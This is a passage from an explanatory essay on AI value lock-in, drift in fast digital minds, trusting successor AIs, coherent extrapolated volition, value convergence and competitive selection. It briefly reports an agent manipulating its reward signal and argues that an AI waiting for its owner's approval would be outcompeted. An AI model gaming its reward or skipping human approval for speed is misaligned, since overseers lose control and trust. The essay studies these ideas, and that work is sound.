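Even a perfectly sealed module would have to define its goals in terms of some model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, meaning its model of what the world consists of. His first example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects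 and may not appear in its model at all, so its goal no longer has a clear meaning even though nobody has tampered with it.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

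De Blanc looks instead for a way to translate the goal. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at either end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searches for translations between the old and new models, in both directions, that make their predictions about movements and sensations match as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, each end of the old corridor matched the same end of the new one, and the new middle location corresponded about half to each of the old middle ones. The agent should still stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

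That goal was easy to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same translation would give full value to the new second location and half value to the middle one. By de Blanc's figures, translating this goal to the new model and back ten times would shrink the agent's preference for the second location over the third to about 1% of its original strength. The goal of standing at the right-hand end would barely change.

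Many human values probably resemble the middle of the corridor more than the ends. "Never kill a person" is fairly clear while each person has one body. It is less clear once a person can run as a thousand copies, or merge with somebody else as Moravec's patients do. Storing the rule perfectly does not settle whether ending one copy breaks it. De Blanc does not offer a general solution either. He calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

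### Resetting minds and consulting the original

If experience can change values, an institution that fears drift can limit how much experience its decision-makers have. This is easy with digital minds, because the institution can restore any of them to an earlier state. In the random walk, where a society moved one unit per subjective year, a mind that returned to its starting point every 100 subjective years would typically stay within 10 units of it, however long the institution lasted.

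A reset also erases what the mind has learned, and an institution that constantly reset everyone could not act competently. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests that minds with little experience should supervise those with more. A researcher might spend years on a problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new design. The supervisors would not understand everything, but they could block anything catastrophic.

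For the hardest questions, the institution would start a fresh copy of the mind it stored at its founding, describe the situation and ask for a verdict. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution meant.

A fresh copy has not drifted, but it knows little about the present. After 80,000 subjective years it might need a very long briefing, which could itself change the copy's values, and whoever wrote the briefing could bias its verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would start many copies, brief each one differently, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the question.

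They would suspect drift in a better-informed mind on any of three signs:

- The original stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the later mind's wishes contradict them.
- There is a short but faithful summary of the later mind's wishes or reasoning that would convince a less-informed version that the later mind had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- The later mind's verdict depends on things that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

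The second sign is the most doubtful. If emulations gave up promises because they could read one another's minds, their founders might be horrified by a summary of the change but accept it after hearing a full account. The test would then treat an endorsed change as drift. The third sign has the opposite weakness. It detects arbitrary changes, but it would not flag a new conclusion that every copy reaches regardless of the order of the arguments.

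An institution that was frightened enough could avoid the question. It could choose a safe but second-best option whenever its minds disagreed, and use weak AI systems to filter out troublesome arguments before anyone else saw them. It could stop philosophical enquiry altogether, which might let even incoherent values last. It could also halt technological development, although a civilisation that never left Earth would end when the Earth did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. They concede that if reflection leads very different minds to the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep other values fixed.

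Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and those about building loyal minds and preventing drift somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their confidence about millions of years seems about right, provided that people first learn how to give an AI the values they intend.

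### Trusting a successor

An institution that does not stagnate will eventually want to replace its minds with better ones, and each mind must then judge whether its successor will keep the same values. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied when an agent can pass some property on to a successor it builds, and that successor to the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Their "tiling agents" act only when they can prove that an action meets a given standard.

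To hand over control, such an agent must prove that whatever its successor proves to be safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the agent is in effect proving that its own proofs are trustworthy. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if I can prove this claim, then it is true" can also prove the claim, even when the claim is false. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything. To stay consistent, the agent can fully trust only a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor could fully trust only a successor with even weaker ones.

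Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the theorem is less of a problem for agents that reason in probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

If each handover is only probably safe, though, the risk accumulates. Suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a lasting flaw. Minds that run at a thousand times human speed and replace themselves once per subjective year would make 80,000 handovers in a human lifetime, with about an 8% chance of at least one flaw. Over a million calendar years, a flaw would be practically certain unless somebody caught and repaired it. Keeping the original available would help, but it might not understand a much more capable successor. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making each new system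 only slightly stronger than the individual minds that test it, and giving the testers an advantage in numbers and computing power.

### The cost to the minds themselves

These methods treat minds that may be conscious as equipment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. If an institution reset a mind running at a thousandfold speedup after every subjective year, the mind would live through the same year of its life about a thousand times per calendar year and lose its memories of that year each time.

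Testing could be worse. They illustrate how much a tester could learn about a person's motives by holding thousands of conversations, some highly stressful, with unlimited digital copies of that person, giving the copies drugs, altering their simulated brain chemistry and immersing them in various environments for years. They do not recommend this, and they add that it may be possible to design minds that such treatment would not harm, but that unscrupulous users would remain a danger either way.

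Cruel or indifferent values would have some advantage in becoming permanent, whether or not fixing anyone's values is desirable. An institution that cared about the welfare of digital minds could not freely reset and interrogate conscious ones, so it would have to find judges that were not conscious or that did not suffer from the treatment. A ruthless institution could use every method at once.

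### Why it may happen this century

MacAskill argues that the means of fixing values may arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive. In August 2025, he cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He expects AGI to speed up technology so much that many of the relevant inventions arrive within years or decades of one another. He estimates that uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

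Some of these reasons don't require the kind of institution that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator could design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, which would then need no surveillance. Individuals could also fix their own values. A zealot might choose to become unable to doubt a religion, or adopt a preference for obeying a certain teacher and for keeping that preference. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might hold them indefinitely.

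The speed of change would itself give people a reason to want stability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In their example, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human leaders who faced events at that pace, let alone at a thousand times the normal one, might install surveillance and loyal AI enforcers to survive the decade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that much of the resources for such measures would go into setting them up, so leaders might then need few more to make their arrangements last far longer.

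MacAskill calls the resulting process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40. If the periods keep doubling, the total passes a million years during the 17th. But the government has to survive every period. With a 95% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all 17 is about 42%, and with a 99% chance it is about 84%. A government would need very reliable control to be confident of lasting a million years, and control that kept improving to be confident of lasting a trillion. MacAskill's argument depends on whether governments can use each period to make the next one safer. Past governments have rarely managed this for long, but none of them had officials who never aged and could be copied.

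## The view that reflection makes later values better or brings them together

Some philosophers think that very different later values could be a gain, even by present standards, though people who want to fix present values permanently usually assume they would be a loss. A mind that had thought for 10,000 subjective years might care about strange things because it understood what its human original cared about better than the original did. If many minds improved their values in this way, they might also come to agree, however different they were at the start. This is called reflective convergence, and the case for it is much weaker than the case for improvement.

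### Values that nobody can appreciate yet

Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions or philosophies. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) suggests that humans may be just as unable to imagine the concerns of "posthumans", beings with far greater capacities than any present human. He thinks some ways of living open to them could be extremely valuable.

Pursuing them need not mean giving up human values. Bostrom uses the philosopher David Lewis's dispositional theory of value. As Bostrom states it, something is a value for a person exactly when that person would want to want it if they were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Hardly anyone is ever in that position, so something can be a value for a person today even though they neither want it nor want to want it.

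Suppose an emulation with a much larger short-term memory comes to love music in which two hundred melodies run at once. Its human original hears only noise. On Lewis's theory, the music is already a value for her if she would want to love it once she could take it in. In that case, the emulation has discovered one of her values rather than diverged from them.

The requirement that a person "want to want" a thing helps exclude cases like heroin. Anyone fully acquainted with heroin might want it, but many addicts wish they didn't. This safeguard is weaker for editable minds, because a mind that deletes its boredom can also delete its regret at having done so. The theory therefore needs to distinguish getting to know a thing, which reveals what a person was already disposed to want, from an alteration that creates a new disposition. Extra memory for music seems to belong in the first category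 and deleting regret in the second, but a great many possible edits lie somewhere in between. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), first published in 1989, allows for this difficulty. Lewis says the questions his definition raises include which conditions are ideal for valuing and who "we" are.

Bostrom sees a version of the problem in Christian theology, where souls lose many of their bodily attributes before they enter heaven, and a sceptic may doubt that the purified soul is still the same person. He thinks that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them, and that people can care about things other than their own survival. He sensibly advises exploring in careful, small steps, but Moravec's patient also took small steps. The dispositional theory shows that a fast mind's strange values could be ours, but it gives an unmodified human no way to check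 whether they are.

### Why a good future might look alien

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* describes the future in which things go right as a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he can't begin to empathise with and whose objectives he could never understand. Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger share this hope. They want human values to mature and their descendants to have goals that would astonish the two of them, and they expect most of their own concrete ideas about the future to look quaint.

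None of the three treats strangeness as a good sign in itself. Yudkowsky expects nearly all futures not shaped by human values to be worthless and mostly dull, such as a universe full of paperclips. He argues that a change counts as an improvement only by some standard, that the standard people use exists only in human brains, and that minds that lost it would have no desire to recover it. Soares expects a similar wasteland from a misaligned AI, though his best guess is that a future shaped by evolved aliens would be much better than an empty universe.

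An onlooker might find it hard to tell good strange futures from bad ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) thinks that even the best future is certain to contain something that would horrify people today. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000. The abolitionists would be glad to see slavery gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He considers letting one broad-minded person inspect the future a powerful AI is about to create and accept or reject it. He calls this a serious matter either way, since the judge might reject a good outcome out of shock.

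### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for getting past the shock starts from a simple case. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he wrongly guesses that it is in box A. He decides to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The case is harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is what sort of AI he would want. He would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he had become by then. Yet today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. Although he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

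Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation but admits they are ad hoc.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing about him today settles which way it will go, his volition about the banana is spread.
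- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want the banana on getting it but would complain indignantly on not getting it.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

Separately, disagreement between people lowers "coherence". Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

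Yudkowsky never assumed that extrapolation would give everyone the same values. In 2004 he thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for people to find. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise has the AI act only to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. It is unclear how much that leaves for the AI to do. A commenter on *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argued that coherence gets harder with further extrapolation, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes. The commenter would find the common ground first and then extrapolate.

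The choice of whom to extrapolate also matters, especially if most future minds are digital. The standard version includes only humans who exist now. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares this to extrapolating only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Everyone else would then depend on how much the executive came to care about them. Digital minds would depend in the same way on humans, whose treatment of farm animals is a bad precedent. Yudkowsky would answer that extrapolated humans could vote to include other minds. Moret argues that they might not, and that the excluded minds would suffer as a result.

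### A mind 10,000 subjective years on

Suppose a woman has herself emulated, and the emulation runs at a thousand times human speed. While she ages ten years, it lives 10,000 subjective years. Its wishes could lie at any of Yudkowsky's distances from her. The wishes in the last column are invented.

| Distance | What it would take to explain | A wish the emulation might have |
|---|---|---|
| Short | She would readily agree on hearing it | To stop resenting her brother |
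| Medium | She would need long education and argument, and then it would seem obvious | To care for her own children no more than for other people's |
| Long | She would find it blankly incomprehensible | To devote a moon to something she has no concept of |

The distance depends on more than how much time has passed. If the emulation spent most of those years gardening, nearly all its wishes might still be short-distance.

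The medium-distance wish could come from an evolutionary debunking argument. Evolution would have made parents favour their own children whether or not those children matter more, so perhaps the feeling that they do deserves less trust. Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values. The woman may follow every step of the argument and still reject its conclusion. If no amount of education would persuade her, the wish is presumably not her volition but the opinion of another mind that started out as her. She can't find out whether it is her volition if the education would take 500 years.

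Yudkowsky's rule for such cases is to trust distant selves more when they forbid than when they command. An 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. It is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake that exists. He could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason. The rule works best with few distant selves. If a billion fast minds could each forbid things for reasons nobody understood, humans might be allowed to do very little.

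He also warns against using the idea in ordinary politics. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a helpful friend should not act on Fred's supposed volition, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's volition while Fred protests. Fast minds that governed slow ones could easily make the same claim.

Digital minds would at least let researchers measure how far values spread apart. Someone could copy the emulation a hundred times, let the copies live separately for 10,000 subjective years, and compare what they want. In the random walk described earlier, copies with no pull on their values would typically end up 100 units from the start and about 141 units from one another. With a pull of 0.1% a year, the figures would be about 22 and 32. Close agreement would therefore show that something was holding the copies' values together, but that could as easily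 be a flaw they all inherited as a good argument. One objection to the experiment is that it would create a hundred people to answer one question.

The emulation also differs from the woman's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky asks what she would want under good conditions for thinking. The emulation has lived for 10,000 years, probably while working to support itself, and whatever it had to believe to keep earning a living is now part of it. Its opinion is evidence about her volition only to the extent that its life resembled careful reflection.

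### Reasons to expect agreement

The most direct argument for convergence comes from moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Mathematicians who have never met prove the same theorems. If ethics has facts too, minds that study it long enough should tend towards the same answers, and fast minds should reach them sooner.

On one version of realism, the goodness of an experience may be part of the experience itself, so that any mind that has the experience becomes inclined to believe it is good. This would push the values of humans, emulations and newly designed minds in the same direction. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill find some merit in this idea but advise against placing any confidence in it.

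Other arguments for this view do not depend on moral realism. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many of their disputes are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Moral opinion in much of the world has moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the status of women. Much of the remaining disagreement may be due to the weakness of human brains. Bostrom has compared the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, just managing an activity that does not suit them. Better minds might settle the questions that still divide people.

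### Moorhouse and MacAskill's case against relying on it

Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that reflection makes values better or brings them together. Their standard is demanding. Most people with power would have to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They would have to pursue whatever is best, and drop a favourite cause if they learned that something else was better. Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume, from an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value.

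They give little weight to present agreement because it mostly concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both fund hospitals. But if each had complete control over what a mind is like, the first may build undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second would regard as a disaster. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church ended polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

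People also have not done much reflecting yet, so any agreement among them now does not show that their values would stay close after much more of it. Two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. As in the random walk, extra subjective time moves the values of fast minds further apart unless something draws them together.

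Recent history may look like moral progress only because it shaped the values people now judge it by. Even if the progress is real, its causes may not last. Oppressed groups won many of the gains by protesting and organising. Chickens can't protest or organise, and designers could build digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it.

People may not want superintelligent advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them today. To illustrate, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

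Wealth may not make people much more altruistic either, even though the rich should have more left for others once their self-interested wants are met. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield.

Their main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view may be so far from what people now want that it doesn't motivate them. If believing a moral truth always motivates, people can avoid learning it, much as they avoid lectures about charity. If belief need not motivate, they can accept the truth without changing what they do. If realism is false, there is no independent moral truth to lead different minds to the same values. Each would reflect in the way it prefers, and ethics has many "free parameters", questions that consistency and correct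 facts leave open. Even two committed hedonists would converge only if they agreed on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best.

Suppose two minds must agree on fifty independent questions to want the same future, and reflection gives them a 90% chance of agreeing on each. Their chance of agreeing on all fifty is about 0.5%. At 99% per question, it is still only about 60%. A realist could fairly object that the questions are not independent, because one sound theory might answer most of them at once. But this objection assumes that such a theory exists, and someone who is not already a realist has little reason to expect one.

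Moorhouse and MacAskill call convergence of the kind they describe unlikely but give no probability for it. Their figures are for the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, as a share of what it could be. MacAskill had earlier put this below 1%. He moved closer to 10% because of some of the arguments in the essay, then came down to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. Most of the remaining hope depends on a minority reaching the right view and trading with everyone else.

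They also doubt a popular middle position, on which humans would agree with one another after reflection but AIs and aliens would not, because shared human preferences are too vague to pick out one future from so many. If anything makes values converge, they think it is more likely to be a feature of the world that would also affect other kinds of mind. This weakens the case for trusting an emulation's reflection over a designed mind's merely because the emulation was once human.

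All this depends on the target being narrow. Someone who would be content with any peaceful, happy and reasonably free future needs much less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill do, and so can be more hopeful.

### Fragile values

The idea of a narrow target is closely related to the claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky thinks that losing one part of human value can ruin the whole, and *Value is Fragile* gives three examples of minds that have almost all of it but lack one part. A mind without boredom might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that did not care about reality might feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

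The closest thing to a general argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds roughly that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. A right set of values and a slightly wrong one rank familiar options in much the same order. But a powerful optimiser with the wrong set searches a far larger range of options and picks the most extreme, where the two rankings may be unrelated. If so, the chosen option is no better, by the right values, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

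Whether this happens depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a life's worth is its pleasure multiplied by its novelty, and somebody mistakenly aims at pleasure alone. An ordinary person has ten units of effort and can't put fewer than four into either, because new experiences are a main source of pleasure. Their life scores 24 or 25 whatever they aim at, so the mistake hardly matters. A designer with a million units and full control who made the same mistake would put everything into pleasure and score zero, whereas an even split would score 250 billion. But if worth is pleasure plus novelty, the mistake makes no difference. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to people who think the parts of value multiply, but many people don't think that. The researcher Katja Grace has also pointed out that his examples are rather special, and Yudkowsky himself concedes that not every small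 loss would be fatal.

### Are humans any safer?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what the fragility of value implies about other people. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with life inside a convincing illusion. If they would still say so after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are "paperclippers", minds whose ideal future is worthless. Human values, like an AI's, come from many half-consistent impulses, and small accidents may decide how a person reconciles them. Classical and negative utilitarians read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but given full power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

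If slight differences in values are fatal, people can't trust even their own later selves, because reading a book or falling in love changes a person's values slightly, and not always for good reasons. The only safe ruler of the universe would be oneself at this exact moment. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would go through a year of such changes about every nine hours, so anyone who accepted this argument would have to distrust their own emulation by the next morning.

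Carlsmith does not accept the bleak conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would bring about something much better than paperclips, and that the premises behind the conclusion are open to question. He names these premises without arguing against each in turn, so the second column below gives one way each could fail.

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nearly all sufficiently smart agents seek power | Some minds may want to do a job and then stop |
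| Someone will optimise the future extremely hard | Rivals may hold each other back, or people may not build such optimisers |
| Under hard optimisation, slightly different values come apart completely | The values may share enough to keep them together even at extremes |
| Losing one part of value ruins the rest | Value may add up instead of multiplying |
| If there are no moral facts, reflection can lead anywhere | Shared biology and upbringing may limit where it leads |

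He also allows for an empirical answer, which is that human values converge to some useful degree when people reflect. He considers this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly.

The premise about extreme optimisation looks like the weakest. Carlsmith returns to it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, where he agrees that even minor flaws are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but says that people don't need to build systems like that. Humans have never had identical values, and they have mostly avoided giving any one person unlimited power. On this view, much of the danger lies in how power is distributed. Competition among many minds is not enough, though, and at least some power has to be held by minds that care about humans.

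A reader of the essay was more optimistic, arguing that if adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for everyone else, population growth would be a disaster. Yet it is far from obvious, on this argument, that anyone would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of eight billion. The comparison is fair for minds of roughly human ability, but it is less reassuring about minds that have a thousand years to plan for every year we have.

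### Doing without convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose dropping the hope of agreement altogether. They argue that much thinking about AI relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias will end up with the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence.

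The quilt metaphor comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing together many different patches than seeing a truth more clearly. Leibo and colleagues contrast an astronomer, who looks for the one real pattern of human values, with a tailor, who joins the material at hand. The stitches stand for conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. These let people live together without agreeing, since a losing party can accept a judge's ruling as legitimate and still think it wrong.

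People who doubt that reflection brings values together point out that many disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. That is true of living humans, but it is weaker evidence about 10,000 years of careful thought, which nobody has tried. Disagreement over what counts as a good argument is more useful evidence. Some communities trust experiments, while others trust scripture or the judgement of elders. If minds disagree about how to reflect as well as what to value, more reflection need not bring them together, however fast they think.

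Leibo and colleagues also point out that people often follow customs that work without knowing why, and can't easily tell an essential rule from a silly one. This also counts against the view that reflection improves values. A fast mind that discarded every value it couldn't justify might throw out some that were holding its society together, and it could make this mistake many times before anyone outside noticed.

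They go further than they need to when they decline to assume convergence even on matters of fact. Yudkowsky, whose approach they criticise, offers a more moderate position. False beliefs about the world make actions fail, so minds that must act in it will tend to agree about physics, but no similar pressure acts on their ultimate goals. One can therefore accept convergence on facts and still doubt that values converge.

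Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by arguing that the methods people use to manage conflict can be studied rigorously, whatever values the groups involved hold. But those methods work only if the participants have reasons to compromise. In their account, stable societies spread power among many centres, and groups make concessions because they depend on one another. Unmodified humans and fast minds depend on one another only if the fast minds need something from the humans.

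## The view that competition decides which values survive

Selection could leave a population of fast minds with values very different from its founders', even if no mind ever changed its own values. How much the minds could keep of what they care about would depend on how fierce the competition became.

Hanson, who expects free copying to push wages down to subsistence, argues that no economy could outrun population growth for long. In a passage quoted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, he calculates that even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, which seems impossible in a galaxy of about 10^70 atoms. Economic growth must therefore slow, but some groups will keep having more descendants than the economy can support comfortably. He points to Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, whose numbers already grow much faster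 than their neighbours'. The only exception he allows is strong central control. Without it, most minds would have little to spare for anything that did not help them survive or multiply.

### Minds that give up their pleasures

Bostrom set out the pessimistic case in a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution. He contrasted minds that spend time on humour, love, art, dancing and philosophy with minds that do only what helps them multiply. Humans can keep up such pastimes partly because some of them bring advantages. Dancing well, for example, shows health and skill that are hard to fake. But digital minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, and dancing would then use time and resources without helping them compete. Minds that gave it up would slowly outcompete those that continued.

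Bostrom also described a worse outcome. Suppose a mind can buy a standard program that does arithmetic better than it does, then one for language, then one for planning. Each purchase makes it more competitive. The end result may be a very productive collection of programs and nobody who experiences anything. His remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, which could change the rules so that minds that spent resources on pleasure were no longer at a disadvantage.

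The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known popular version of the idea in 2014. He called the process Moloch, after the god whose worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory in war. In one of his examples, rats reach an empty island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend longer looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. After some generations no rat makes art, although none wanted art to end, and the survivors are as hungry as before.

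Alexander lists four things that have spared humans from this so far:

- In recent centuries, wealth has grown faster than population.
- Bodies have limits. A slave who never sleeps does little work, and a woman can have only about one baby every nine months.
- Businesses and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters.
- People can agree on rules and enforce them.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" lists four things that keep competition from destroying human values: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and shared rules. Digital minds would weaken at least the first three. They could use up spare resources by copying themselves, and they need no sleep. To illustrate the third, Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation that has to offer tolerable wages because otherwise nobody will work there. Once a robot picks coffee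 more cheaply, the owner no longer has to care what the workers want. That leaves rules, and Alexander concludes that only a power friendly to human values and strong enough to suppress all competition could enforce them permanently.

His readers objected that rulers are rarely above competition. He had described a monarch as someone who has permanently won, but real monarchs depend on generals and officials who may replace them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead that he seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That could well be enough to stop neighbours from polluting a shared lake, but no amount of kindness would save the artistic rats, who lose because art takes time. Kindness that used up food and brought none back would disappear in the same way.

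### Races that an agreement can stop

Alexander's examples mix two problems that Carlsmith separated in a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete. One is that some races leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Two countries that fear each other both build missiles, though both would rather have fewer and spend the money on something else. Civilisations racing to settle the galaxy might burn most of its resources to arrive first. Since every party would gain from an agreement, Carlsmith is optimistic that many such races can be avoided, especially if better technology makes promises easier to check.

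He thinks a harder problem arises when good values are themselves a handicap, because the rival then benefits from the competition as it stands and has no reason to agree to anything.

Whether human values can compete is a separate question from whether humans can compete as workers, which Carlsmith thinks they eventually can't. Parents who are bad at fighting can still hire a guard to protect their children, and the parents' values then direct the guard's work. Humans might likewise own AIs that earn money and fight on their behalf, so human values could stay competitive long after human labour no longer is.

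The main reason for hope is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the researcher Paul Christiano developed for AI in 2019. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

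The idea, applied to values, is that a mind that wants happy people can copy every move of a mind that wants paperclips. It can earn, expand and defend itself in the same way, and differ only in how it finally spends what it has gained. If every mind can do this, no mind's values give it an advantage, and minds with each kind of values keep roughly the share of resources they started with.

Christiano applied the assumption only to what people want for the long term. Someone who cares mainly about the present will spend now and have less influence later, which he regarded as a one-time loss. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that this loss could be most of what matters if people would, on reflection, wish they had cared more about the future. He also doubted that an AI could respect its owner's wishes and still compete, because humans make mistakes that a rival AI working for itself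 would not. Speed would add to the problem, since an AI running at a thousand times human speed would lose almost a subjective week if it waited ten minutes for its owner's approval.

### Locusts and other handicaps

Carlsmith's clearest case against the assumption is a mind he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1% sooner. A locust would burn the galaxy and refuse to sign a treaty against burning galaxies. A paperclip maximiser would gladly sign the treaty and leave the galaxy intact, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

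Carl Shulman considered this contest in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), where two neighbouring civilisations set out at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they too can travel at close to the maximum speed. If the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

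This argument depends on the Eudaimonians being able to keep what they reach. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about a kind of war that has never been fought. If attackers have the advantage, peaceful minds would have to keep up in an arms race that locusts enjoy.

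He gives several other ways in which a mind's values might hold it back:

- *Scruples.* It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rivals do not.
- *Harmful methods.* If the most productive way to organise work makes the workers suffer, a mind that cares about suffering can't copy it without causing the thing it wants to prevent.
- *Dependants.* A mind that protects unmodified humans has a weak point that others can threaten.
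- *Persuasion.* Some values may be easier to talk people into than others.
- *Reflection.* A mind that stops to ask whether its plan is wrong loses time to one that never asks.
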